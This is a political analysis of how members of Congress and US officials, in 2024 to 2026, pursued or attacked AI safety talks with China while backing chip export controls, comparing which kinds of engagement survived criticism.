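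### The nearest Republican equivalent

No Republican signed the Van Hollen or Meeks letters. The closest Republican counterpart in the Senate came from Jim Banks of Indiana, who wrote to five senior officials on 13 May, while Trump was travelling to his summit in Beijing. Banks called it "wholly appropriate" for AI to be on the agenda (Senator Jim Banks's office, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). A month later he described the contest with China as a moral race.

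Banks shares more of the Democrats' worries than his speeches suggest. He wrote that it was unsettled whether people could control powerful AI systems, and that the leading companies themselves thought superintelligence might pose risks that scientists don't yet understand. But he considered it naive to seek a "grand bargain" or an arms-control treaty with China, citing the difficulty of monitoring compliance and what he called the Communist Party's history of deception.

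He proposed instead that Washington adopt any policy that would serve American interests even if China cheated, and ask China to do the same.

Much of what the Democrats requested passes the test. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents and testing models before release are both useful to the American government whatever China does. A mutual pause fails because America would lose ground if China carried on. Banks said explicitly that the United States must be first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research.

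However, the test excludes every deal in which each country gives up something only because the other does, and negotiation adds most in those deals. If America would adopt a rule anyway, China gains nothing by promising to follow it. The senators who signed Van Hollen's letter wanted verification because they hoped to go beyond such rules.

Banks was in a strong position to make the argument. He has a hawkish record and doesn't face voters until 2030, Trump won Indiana by 19 points, and Trump had already decided to go to Beijing. The hawk's advantage could explain his letter, but party loyalty and a safe seat could explain it equally well.

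| Letter (2026) | Signers | What they asked for | How they guarded against looking soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Banks, Republican | Dialogue on a narrow range of AI issues | Rejected arms-control deals and insisted on the American lead |
| 18 September | 29 House Democrats | Shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, limits on spread to third parties, talks between researchers | Called the dialogue "focused and practical" and cited disagreements with China |
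| 23 September | 17 Senate Democrats | A formal agreement with verification, and consideration of a pause | Tied the agreement to American safety and leadership |
| 24 September | Problem Solvers Caucus, both parties | Coordination on testing and incident reporting | Wanted consequences for cyber activity |

In the spring, Responsible Statecraft called Bernie Sanders the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation on AI risk. By late September, 46 Democrats had signed one of the two party letters. Democrats changed far more in public than Republicans did. If Trump's agreement to hold talks in May had freed members who had been afraid to speak, Republicans should have changed most, because they had the most to gain from his political cover.

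Republicans may have seen no need to write to a president who was already doing what they wanted, and many may not have been interested in talks anyway. Trump's decision was also only one of the things that changed over the summer. The House Democrats cited a warning, issued the week before by researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that AI without guardrails could endanger humanity. That warning could have brought in members who had been inattentive rather than afraid of looking soft on China.

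### Asking for talks and attacking chip sales on the same day

On 23 September, Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter and joined Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey at a news conference, where Schumer said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Schumer also called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", Roll Call reported.

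The White House spokesman replied that Democrats had done nothing while Biden let technology go abroad, and that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". He did not argue that selling chips to China was good policy. The Biden administration had allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China, but it had also introduced the strict controls of October 2022. Each side accused the other of weakness, as in the 2020 presidential campaign.

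Schumer's charge was also out of proportion to the legal sales. The administration had licensed Nvidia's older H200 chips for China in May, but Nvidia reported that those sales made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Chinese buyers had shown little interest. The administration had tried to stop chip smuggling, which is a separate problem.

Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous, and more dangerous in the hands of China's army, has good reason to support safety talks and oppose chip sales. Export controls limit what technology China can get, while a safety agreement would set rules for how both countries build and use it.

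These senators had held both positions for some time. In late 2025, Van Hollen, Warren and Luján signed a letter demanding that Trump restore export controls he had suspended during trade talks (*Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office). After the Beijing summit in May 2026, ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, said dialogue was "important to maintain" but that Trump had achieved nothing of importance to Americans. They thought talks on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors could be useful if they didn't lead to weaker safeguards on technology, according to Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*.

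Supporting an AI agreement with China while opposing chip sales to it is also useful in a campaign. If an opponent accuses a senator of trusting China on AI, the senator can answer that they tried to stop Trump from selling it chips. Polls suggest that a majority of Americans would agree with both positions. And while Democrats were out of power, they could ask for an agreement and leave Trump to take the blame if China broke it.

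Negotiating with Beijing on these terms would be harder. Chinese diplomats complained about export controls at the official AI talks in 2024, and they may again want looser controls in return for an agreement. Neither IANS's account nor the published excerpts include anything America would offer instead. A Democratic president who inherited both demands might have to choose between them, and would then face attacks like Schumer's from Republicans.

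### How party loyalty moves the attack

In August 2025, after Republican hawks had spent years demanding tighter controls, Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a fee. In a letter released by Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), six senior Democrats asked him to reverse the decision. They wrote that the sales "run counter to U.S. national security interests" and that the fee might be illegal.

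The hawks mostly kept raising general concerns about China without challenging the president, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*. No Republican joined a Democratic attempt to have Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testify about the deal. Banks's spokesperson called Trump "the strongest president we've ever had on China" and said the senator trusted his judgment. But John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, openly opposed the sales. Republicans also expressed some frustration but took no action when Trump repeatedly put off enforcing the law that required TikTok's sale.

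Democrats made the "soft on China" attack instead. Slotkin said the administration had "repeatedly caved" to China, a year after Republicans had been calling her "Shanghai Slotkin".

The hawks kept writing bills to limit chip sales, and they presented them as help for the president. In November 2025, Tom Cotton co-sponsored a resolution by the Democrat Chris Coons on keeping advanced chips from China. It came days after Trump had said on television that China could not have Nvidia's best chips (Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025)), so Cotton could support it without contradicting the president. When Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in spring 2026, he said it would "bolster President Trump's national security strategy" (Senator Jim Banks's office's *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026)). Warren co-sponsored the bill, though she had been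 attacking that strategy for months.

A resolution before the May summit shows how the two parties can support the same text but use it differently. Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, led 16 senators from both parties in expressing concern about the threat from China. Coons's office (2026) criticized Trump in a separate statement, which said Trump had shown a willingness to make "major concessions".

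| Measure | Lead sponsor | What it would do | Progress by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks | Make chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern | The Senate passed it in the defence bill for fiscal 2026; negotiators removed it |
| Chip tracking bill | Cotton | Require location tracking on advanced chips and reports of diversion | A House committee approved a version 42 to 0; Senate leaders on defence agreed to add it to the bill for fiscal 2027 |
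| Equipment bill | Ricketts, with Schumer, Risch and Kim | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to adversaries | In the same Senate amendment |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks | Keep advanced chips from China's military and surveillance agencies | Introduced in the Senate |

All four measures have Republican lead sponsors, so the party's hawks were willing to restrain the president's policy through legislation as long as they didn't have to accuse him of weakness.

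Presenting the GAIN AI Act as consistent with Trump's policy did not save it once his own staff opposed it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on technology policy, told Axios that the act would let Congress regain some control over exports "without going against the president's H20 policy", referring to the chips in the August deal. According to The Asia Group, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, still opposed it, as did Nvidia, which had greatly increased its lobbying.

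The bill that the committee approved unanimously in March 2026 was easier for Republicans to support. Tracking chips helps the government enforce its rules, whatever they are, and the administration was itself trying to stop smuggling. Republicans could vote for the bill without telling Trump to cancel a sale. The vote shows agreement on enforcement, but it is weak evidence of how many Republicans would have openly opposed the president.

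In September the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which contained the tracking and equipment provisions, was stalled until after the elections. Industry groups had asked congressional leaders to remove the tracking provision, and the Dutch government objected to the equipment bill on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act was dropped during the final negotiations. On 1 December Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader for the next Congress (Jalonick and Cappelletti, 2026, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*). From January he can bring chip bills to the Senate floor himself, and he will no longer be able to blame Republicans if they don't get a vote there.

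Xi's visit provided a clearer example of Republican loyalty to Trump. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, accused Republican senators of blocking his bipartisan resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad, which had passed in committee (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026)). Condemning Beijing over human rights is normally among the easiest things for Congress to agree on. Republicans may have had procedural objections, but the timing suggests that they didn't want to embarrass Trump in front of Xi.

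Chuck Grassley, Ted Cruz, Roger Wicker and several other Republican senators did raise human rights that week, by joining Democrats in asking Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Their request gave Trump the chance to be tough on China, whereas a resolution would have made Congress look tougher than he was.

Meanwhile, the two parties had made their usual arguments. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said Trump was "giving away the store". Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the presidents for working together constructively and called the relationship between their countries "too big to fail".

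Party loyalty seems to determine whom members attack more than their views on China do. While Trump was negotiating, it kept Republicans, the party most likely to condemn AI talks, from attacking them, and Democrats attacked his concessions on chips and trade. Republicans would have no such loyalty to a Democratic president, and nothing they did in 2025 and 2026 suggests that they would refrain from attacking the same talks if a Democrat held them.

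### Members who went to China

A trip to Beijing can also invite attacks, and it produces photographs that opponents can use. Few members have gone since the pandemic. Schumer took five other senators from both parties in October 2023. Daines went alone in March 2025, attended a business forum and met the premier, Li Qiang. Adam Smith, a Democrat from Washington state, led a group that September in the first visit by House members since 2019. His group included the Democrats Ro Khanna of California and Chrissy Houlahan and the Republican Michael Baumgartner. The Asia Group expected Daines to lead another bipartisan delegation in 2026, before Trump's own trip.

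None of the leading visitors seems to have suffered much politically. Democrats have just chosen Schumer as their leader again. Khanna later became the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China. Daines made engagement part of his political identity. The Asia Group describes him as trying to become the Senate Republicans' "chief" diplomat to China, and he still defended engagement in September 2026. In his state, both Senate candidates had competed in 2024 to look tougher on Chinese purchases of farmland.

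When Schumer attacked Trump over chips that month, the White House replied to Roll Call about Biden's record on exports and didn't bring up Schumer's meeting with Xi.

Tim Walz's visits to China, by contrast, drew attacks in 2024, although he had gone as a teacher and tour organiser with far less influence over policy. The members of Congress were probably helped by travelling in mixed-party groups, since a Republican who condemned Schumer's delegation would also have been condemning three Republican senators. Official visitors can also use a trip to show toughness, as Schumer did when he publicly told Xi that he was disappointed by China's response to the Hamas attack on Israel two days earlier. Walz was also a candidate for vice-president, and opponents examine a national candidate's past much more closely than a senator's schedule.

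Schumer, Khanna and Daines had to please colleagues and party leaders at least as much as swing voters, so their careers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who travelled with Schumer, is a better case because he faced re-election in 2026 in a state that Trump had won. A search of the advertisements against him would show whether Republicans thought the trip was worth attacking.

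These visits are also only indirect evidence about AI. Smith's delegation discussed trade, territorial disputes and fentanyl, according to The Asia Group. The visits show that members can talk to Chinese leaders and keep their positions, but not that they could keep them after returning from Beijing with a proposal to limit American AI.

### Letters for talks, bills for chips

Members of Congress requested AI talks with China in 2026 through letters to the administration, but put their tougher positions on chips into bills. Members who dislike a letter can decline to sign it, while a bill can force everyone to take a position and can become law. This suggests members were willing to ask Trump to cooperate with China but not to make their colleagues vote on it.

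Much of this has an ordinary explanation. Presidents, not Congress, negotiate with foreign governments, while Congress can write export controls itself. Congress could still do more than send letters. It could fund a permanent team for AI talks, or require the administration to report on how the talks are going. Either measure could go into the defence bill, where members already put many measures on China.

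Members may also have avoided a bill because they couldn't agree on rules for American companies. In mid-September, Semafor found no consensus in Congress on AI regulation (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with the industry, while Democrats and safety groups worried that talks in the Senate Commerce Committee would let companies police themselves. It is difficult to ask China for mandatory testing when testing at home is voluntary, and that would be true even if no voter cared about China.

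AI safety became more prominent in the Democratic Party during the contest for Senate Democratic leader, but China did not feature. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Van Hollen, that the next leader must deliver on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety". In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he proposed a select committee on AI and independent evaluation of models, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves.

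*The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reports that Van Hollen lost the vote on 1 December, with 12 senators supporting him. Jalonick and Cappelletti attribute his challenge to calls for change after the party's large gains in November, and he and Schumer had signed the same demands on chips, so his loss is not evidence that senators rejected his letter to Trump.

Hickenlooper's letter did not mention China. He was writing to two colleagues about the Senate's agenda, so he may not have left China out from caution. But the first objection to an American ban on self-improving AI will be that China might go ahead without one. Banks had already raised it in May, when he wrote that America must reach self-improving AI first. Democrats who pursue a ban will have to say whether they would accept falling behind or would seek the same ban from Beijing. If they negotiate,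 they will have to defend a much larger bargain with China than talks about accidents, and Trump has done nothing to shield them from attacks over it.

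## Which kinds of AI engagement have survived attack

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI, endorsed human control of weapons and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Private experts also kept meeting. In this section, an effort survived if, after public criticism or a change of president, its organisers continued or renewed it, or the other American party took it up.

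Most of these efforts drew little criticism. Only the US-China science agreement was renewed after a long public attack, and the new version leaves AI out. The other cases mostly show what American politicians have not attacked. This helps anyone deciding what to propose, but it is weaker evidence about how to withstand an attack.

### What the Biden administration tried in 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials from both countries met for the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

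Politicians paid little attention to the Geneva talks, and the sharpest criticism came later, from specialists such as McGuire. The talks lapsed while Biden was still president, so neither political attacks nor a change of president ended them. Officials may have been reluctant to push for another round in an election year, but the unproductive first meeting is enough to explain why none took place. The Geneva format failed, and official talks returned only in May 2026, when Trump, a Republican, agreed to them.

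When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Kamala Harris lost the presidential election, both governments affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because this was already its policy, while China had not made the commitment before.

The principle also had support in both parties. In 2023 three Democrats and a Republican, Ken Buck of Colorado, introduced a bill to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons. A month after the Lima statement, Congress put a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal 2025. Anyone who called the statement soft on China would have been criticising a rule that Congress was adopting for US forces. Trump does not appear to have disowned the statement, and in November 2026 he reached a broader understanding with Xi on military AI.

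The science agreement was much harder to preserve. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and it sets the terms for joint research by the two governments' agencies. The governments had usually renewed it every five years. In June 2023, two months before it was due to expire, Mike Gallagher and nine other House Republicans asked the State Department to let it end. They argued that China would use joint research to help its military, and cited a weather balloon project under the agreement. The US Air Force had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon four months earlier.

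The Biden administration extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, while it negotiated new terms, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024, ten weeks before the election. On 13 December it signed a new version that covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors. The new version also adds protections for researchers and rules on access to data.

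Republican critics still objected. John Moolenaar, by then chairman of the Select Committee, said the outgoing administration was trying to tie Trump's hands. But the Trump administration does not appear to have ended the agreement, which runs until August 2029.

The administration signed only when voters could no longer punish it, as one would expect if officials feared attack. But negotiators also needed time to agree on new terms with Beijing, and the lapse may have given them some leverage.

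### Talks outside government

Private dialogues on AI have continued under presidents of both parties. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University began one on AI and national security in 2019, during Trump's first term, and continued it under Biden. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, began in Britain in October 2023. They met in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, after Trump returned to office.

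Track 1.5 dialogues are meetings that mix officials with private participants. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reports that one such series began in 2023 and held its third round on 25 August 2026, with AI on the agenda. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee hosted the meeting, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). About 40 people took part. The Chinese participants included government officials, while the Americans came from business and foreign-policy circles. Both reports are from Chinese state media, which have an interest in presenting the meeting as a success, but the basic facts are probably right.

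No American politician seems to have attacked an event co-hosted by the Chinese Communist Party, though such an event would be easy to attack. Critics have attacked other private contacts, most visibly Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026, which he held anyway.

Private dialogues last partly because they don't need a president's permission and their organisers don't lose their positions after an election. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that voters or politicians approve of them.

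### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent announced that the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The governments signed nothing at that summit, as Stan noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), shortly before Xi's return visit in September.

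Officials finally discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, just before Xi arrived. Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on creating a channel for reporting incidents. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two governments had already held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva.

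At the summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). According to China's account, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*). The governments then announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

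The two announcements differed. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its text. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

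On a strict count, the dialogue has been held once, in September, as one item in trade talks and before it had a name. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments regard the September session as the first. They may also count Trump and Xi's discussion of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. As of 5 December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a separate November meeting.

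China's government has not committed to a single channel for discussing AI. Two days after Xi returned home, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking through the dialogue "and other channels", and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

The US-China dialogue on AI has survived two difficult events in the United States. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterms. Then The New York Times reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman of working for Chinese intelligence, and that she had had an affair with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked, according to The Straits Times' *US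 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It was a bad time for AI talks with Beijing, but Trump did not cancel them.

Neither event was an attack on the dialogue itself. Many Democrats had asked for such talks, and Republicans had little desire to criticise Trump's talks. The dialogue has also not yet faced a change of president, so it is too early to say that it has survived.

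### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. They also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. At the meeting, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

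The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The wider version would cover a drone choosing its own target, which the narrower one might allow as long as a person had ordered the operation.

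It is unclear which version Xi accepted. The written statements released after the talks did not include the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Even so, the Shenzhen understanding is the best sign that the Lima statement outlasted Biden's presidency. Trump, a Republican, accepted much the same idea, extended it beyond nuclear weapons and let his treasury secretary present it as a major achievement. He may not have been thinking of Lima, though, since human control of weapons is an obvious thing for two nuclear powers to agree on.

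China hawks were focused on other issues. When Moolenaar appeared on *Face the Nation* around the time of the trip, he discussed Nvidia, Trump's travels in Asia and the need for a law on export controls, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026).

### Proposals that never became policy

Before Biden and Xi met in California in 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. At the meeting, they agreed only to hold talks. They agreed to the nuclear pledge a year later, and the two countries have still not banned autonomous weapons.

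Proposals to restrict AI development have done worse. In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. At his meeting with Xi that week, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue that came out of the summit includes no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

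A congressional hearing on 23 September examined a more ambitious idea, a binding and verifiable agreement between the US and China on catastrophic AI risks. Ro Khanna followed up with letters to the heads of three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, asking whether they were building systems that could improve themselves, whether they had "kill switches" and what they thought about international verification. He also asked the director of national intelligence for two formal assessments of the threat from increasingly powerful AI, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

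Khanna used his letters to work on an agreement without the president. He could at least put the companies' answers, or their refusal to answer, on record. The letters also sounded tough because he was demanding information from Chinese firms.

No well-known "soft on China" attack defeated any of these proposals. The president didn't want them, so opponents had no need to attack them.

### Comparing the cases feature by feature

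The table shows which cases had each of seven features that supporters of engagement often assume protect it from attack. "Track II" includes the Track 1.5 series, and the table includes the mutual pause as a failed proposal. A case counts as paired with tough measures if its sponsors were also restricting China's access to technology or calling for such restrictions.

| Feature | Geneva talks | Nuclear statement | Science agreement | Track II | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Shenzhen understanding | Mutual pause |
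|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| No transfer of technology | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Military or nuclear danger | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| No binding duty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low publicity | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| President owns it | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
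| Paired with tough measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Public attack | Little | Hardly any | Sustained | Some | Little | Little so far | Little |
| What became of it | One meeting; idea revived in 2026 | Wider version in 2026 | Renewed without AI | Continues | One exchange so far | Too recent to judge | Not adopted |

Some entries are matters of judgement. The Super Intelligence Dialogue gets "partly" for technology because officials plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which is a kind of know-how. It gets "partly" for tough measures because Trump was licensing some chip sales to China when he agreed to the dialogue.

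A narrow subject probably makes agreement easier. The nuclear statement and the Geneva talks came from the same president in the same year. The statement covered a single decision, and both governments published its wording, while the talks covered AI risks in general and produced nothing. But the presidents settled the nuclear statement themselves, which may also explain the agreement, and Trump's dialogue is as broad as the Geneva talks and has not drawn more criticism.

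Whether the engagement transfers technology to China seems to matter more. Trump allowed chip sales to China and opened AI talks with it, so the president and the foreign government were the same in both cases. Democrats attacked the sales but asked for the talks. Several Republican hawks also tried to stop the sales, while Senator Jim Banks endorsed a limited dialogue. This is the clearest contrast in the record, although chip sales also enrich a company, which gives opponents another reason to attack them.

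The science agreement supports the same conclusion. Its critics had focused on technology that might help China's military, and the Biden administration removed the most sensitive fields before signing. Moolenaar still attacked the narrower agreement, but the changes made it easier to defend.

The Biden administration completed the nuclear statement and the science agreement within four weeks of each other. Hardly anyone attacked the statement. The obvious explanation is that voters understand the danger of a machine starting a nuclear war, while they may see less danger in ending joint research on earthquakes or the weather. Another possible explanation is that the statement, unlike the science agreement, didn't involve sharing knowledge. It is impossible to tell from these two cases which difference mattered.

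The evidence is mixed on whether binding duties make engagement more vulnerable to attack. In September 2026 Trump accepted a nonbinding dialogue but declined to pursue a mutual pause, which would have bound both countries. However, the science agreement is the most formal of these arrangements, and it survived the most criticism. Binding duties may do more to discourage presidents from making agreements than to provoke attacks.

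Two meetings in 2026 differed in how publicly they were held. Sanders announced his panel in advance and held it at the Capitol, and a cabinet member attacked it. The Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing got little attention in America, although the Communist Party was a host and AI was on the agenda. If contact with the Party were enough to cause an attack, the Beijing meeting should have drawn more criticism than the panel. Sanders was also a more tempting target than the Asia Society, because he is a famous senator whom Republicans already liked to attack.

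Publicized engagement can also survive attack. Trump announced his AI dialogue at a state visit and drew less criticism for it than Sanders did for inviting a few scientists.

Trump's personal involvement is the most likely reason Republicans have been reluctant to attack his AI dialogue with China. The dialogue closely resembles Biden's Geneva talks in content, and both presidents agreed to talks at a summit with Xi. But Biden left the follow-up to officials, while Trump raised AI at three summits in seven months and let Bessent lead the work. Unlike Biden, Trump is also a Republican with a hawkish reputation, and that may be what protected him. His involvement has kept the subject alive, but it has so far produced no more dedicated meetings than Biden's approach did.

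Tough measures don't reliably prevent attacks. The Biden administration announced new chip controls on 2 December 2024, eleven days before it signed the science agreement, and Moolenaar attacked the agreement anyway. A researcher could also compare Trump's two most recent summits by counting the critical statements that members of Congress made in the week around each. In September, Chuck Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. In November, the administration tightened those controls just before the meeting. The election between the summits would make the comparison uneven, because members had less reason to attack afterwards.

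The table has only seven cases, while its seven features allow at least 128 combinations. The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding match on all seven features, and every other pair of cases differs on at least three. The two matching cases involved presidents from different parties and had similar results, which suggests that either party can safely promise human control over weapons.

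### How Bessent defends engagement

Bessent has defended AI talks with China in public more often than any other official. On 10 November 2026, a week after the midterms, he spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a group that promotes contact between the two countries.

He said the United States had begun the dialogue at Trump's direction. Its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command of the technology and create a direct channel for serious incidents. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

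This defence does not require trusting Beijing, because a hotline for accidents is useful between enemies, perhaps more than between friends. Bessent also pre-empted the charge that he was naive by mentioning the two countries' differences himself, and crediting Trump made it harder for a Republican to object. He took the same approach to trade, saying that the aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple" and that relations should rest on "balance and reciprocity" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

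His audience that night was friendly, so the speech is weak evidence of what would persuade hostile voters. But he had been making a tougher version of the case elsewhere for months. In May he told CNBC that the United States could hold AI talks because it was "in the lead". In June he said the "biggest risk" for America in AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

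Bessent may believe all of this, and negotiators often talk tough before a meeting to improve their position. Whatever his reasons, an opponent would struggle to portray him as putting cooperation before winning.

After Shenzhen, he separated safety from competition altogether. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He argued that the rule about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". This argument works well for weapons, because a country doesn't obviously fall behind by keeping a person in charge of a major attack, but it would not work for a pause in AI development, which would directly affect who gets ahead.

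Bessent's case for talks depends on the American lead, so if China caught up, his reason for talking would disappear just when Chinese models had become more dangerous. Other defenders make arguments that would last longer. James Walkinshaw, speaking to Robles and DiMolfetta, appealed to a danger that both countries face, and Khanna told the Chinese companies that neither country wins if humans lose control of AI, which holds whichever country is ahead. Former officials told Chow that talks are a source of insight into China. A hawk can accept that argument too, although Beijing can learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings.

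Bessent's plan to compare notes with the Chinese government on testing models is hard to reconcile with his April attack on Sanders over a panel discussion, since the plan arguably gives Beijing more influence than a panel would. The two positions are consistent only if the objection is to who is talking to the Chinese, as one would expect if attacks depend more on the speaker than on the content.

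### Cheap commitments and missing proposals

Most of the surviving efforts require little of the United States. The Lima statement repeated existing American policy. The Super Intelligence Dialogue commits officials to meet, and the incident channel commits them to very little until the governments define what counts as an incident. These arrangements may have lasted because nobody had a reason to oppose them. If so, copying their features would not protect a more demanding proposal.

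A commitment that carries little political risk when it is made can still become valuable. If an AI system caused a serious accident, a working channel between the two governments could prevent one from mistaking it for an attack. Using the channel could also be politically risky, because an American official might have to tell Beijing about a failure at an American laboratory, and an opponent could describe that as handing secrets to China. Nobody knows whether the channel would stay open after its first use.

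The table also omits ideas that officials dropped before proposing them, which can completely hide the effect of a feature such as narrow scope. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials think of 20 narrow proposals and 20 broad ones, then privately drop 5 of the narrow ones and 15 of the broad ones for fear of attack. If 12 of the 15 remaining narrow proposals and 4 of the 5 remaining broad ones survive after being made public, the survival rate in the table is 80% for both kinds.

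| | Ideas | Made public | Survived | Share of public proposals | Share of all ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 15 | 12 | 80% | 60% |
| Broad | 20 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20% |

Someone who studied only the public proposals would conclude that a narrow subject makes no difference, even though narrow ideas were three times as likely as broad ones to become lasting policy. Broad proposals will also look safer than they are if officials make them only when they have unusually strong backing. Trump's dialogue may be an example, since few other American politicians could have announced it with so little opposition.
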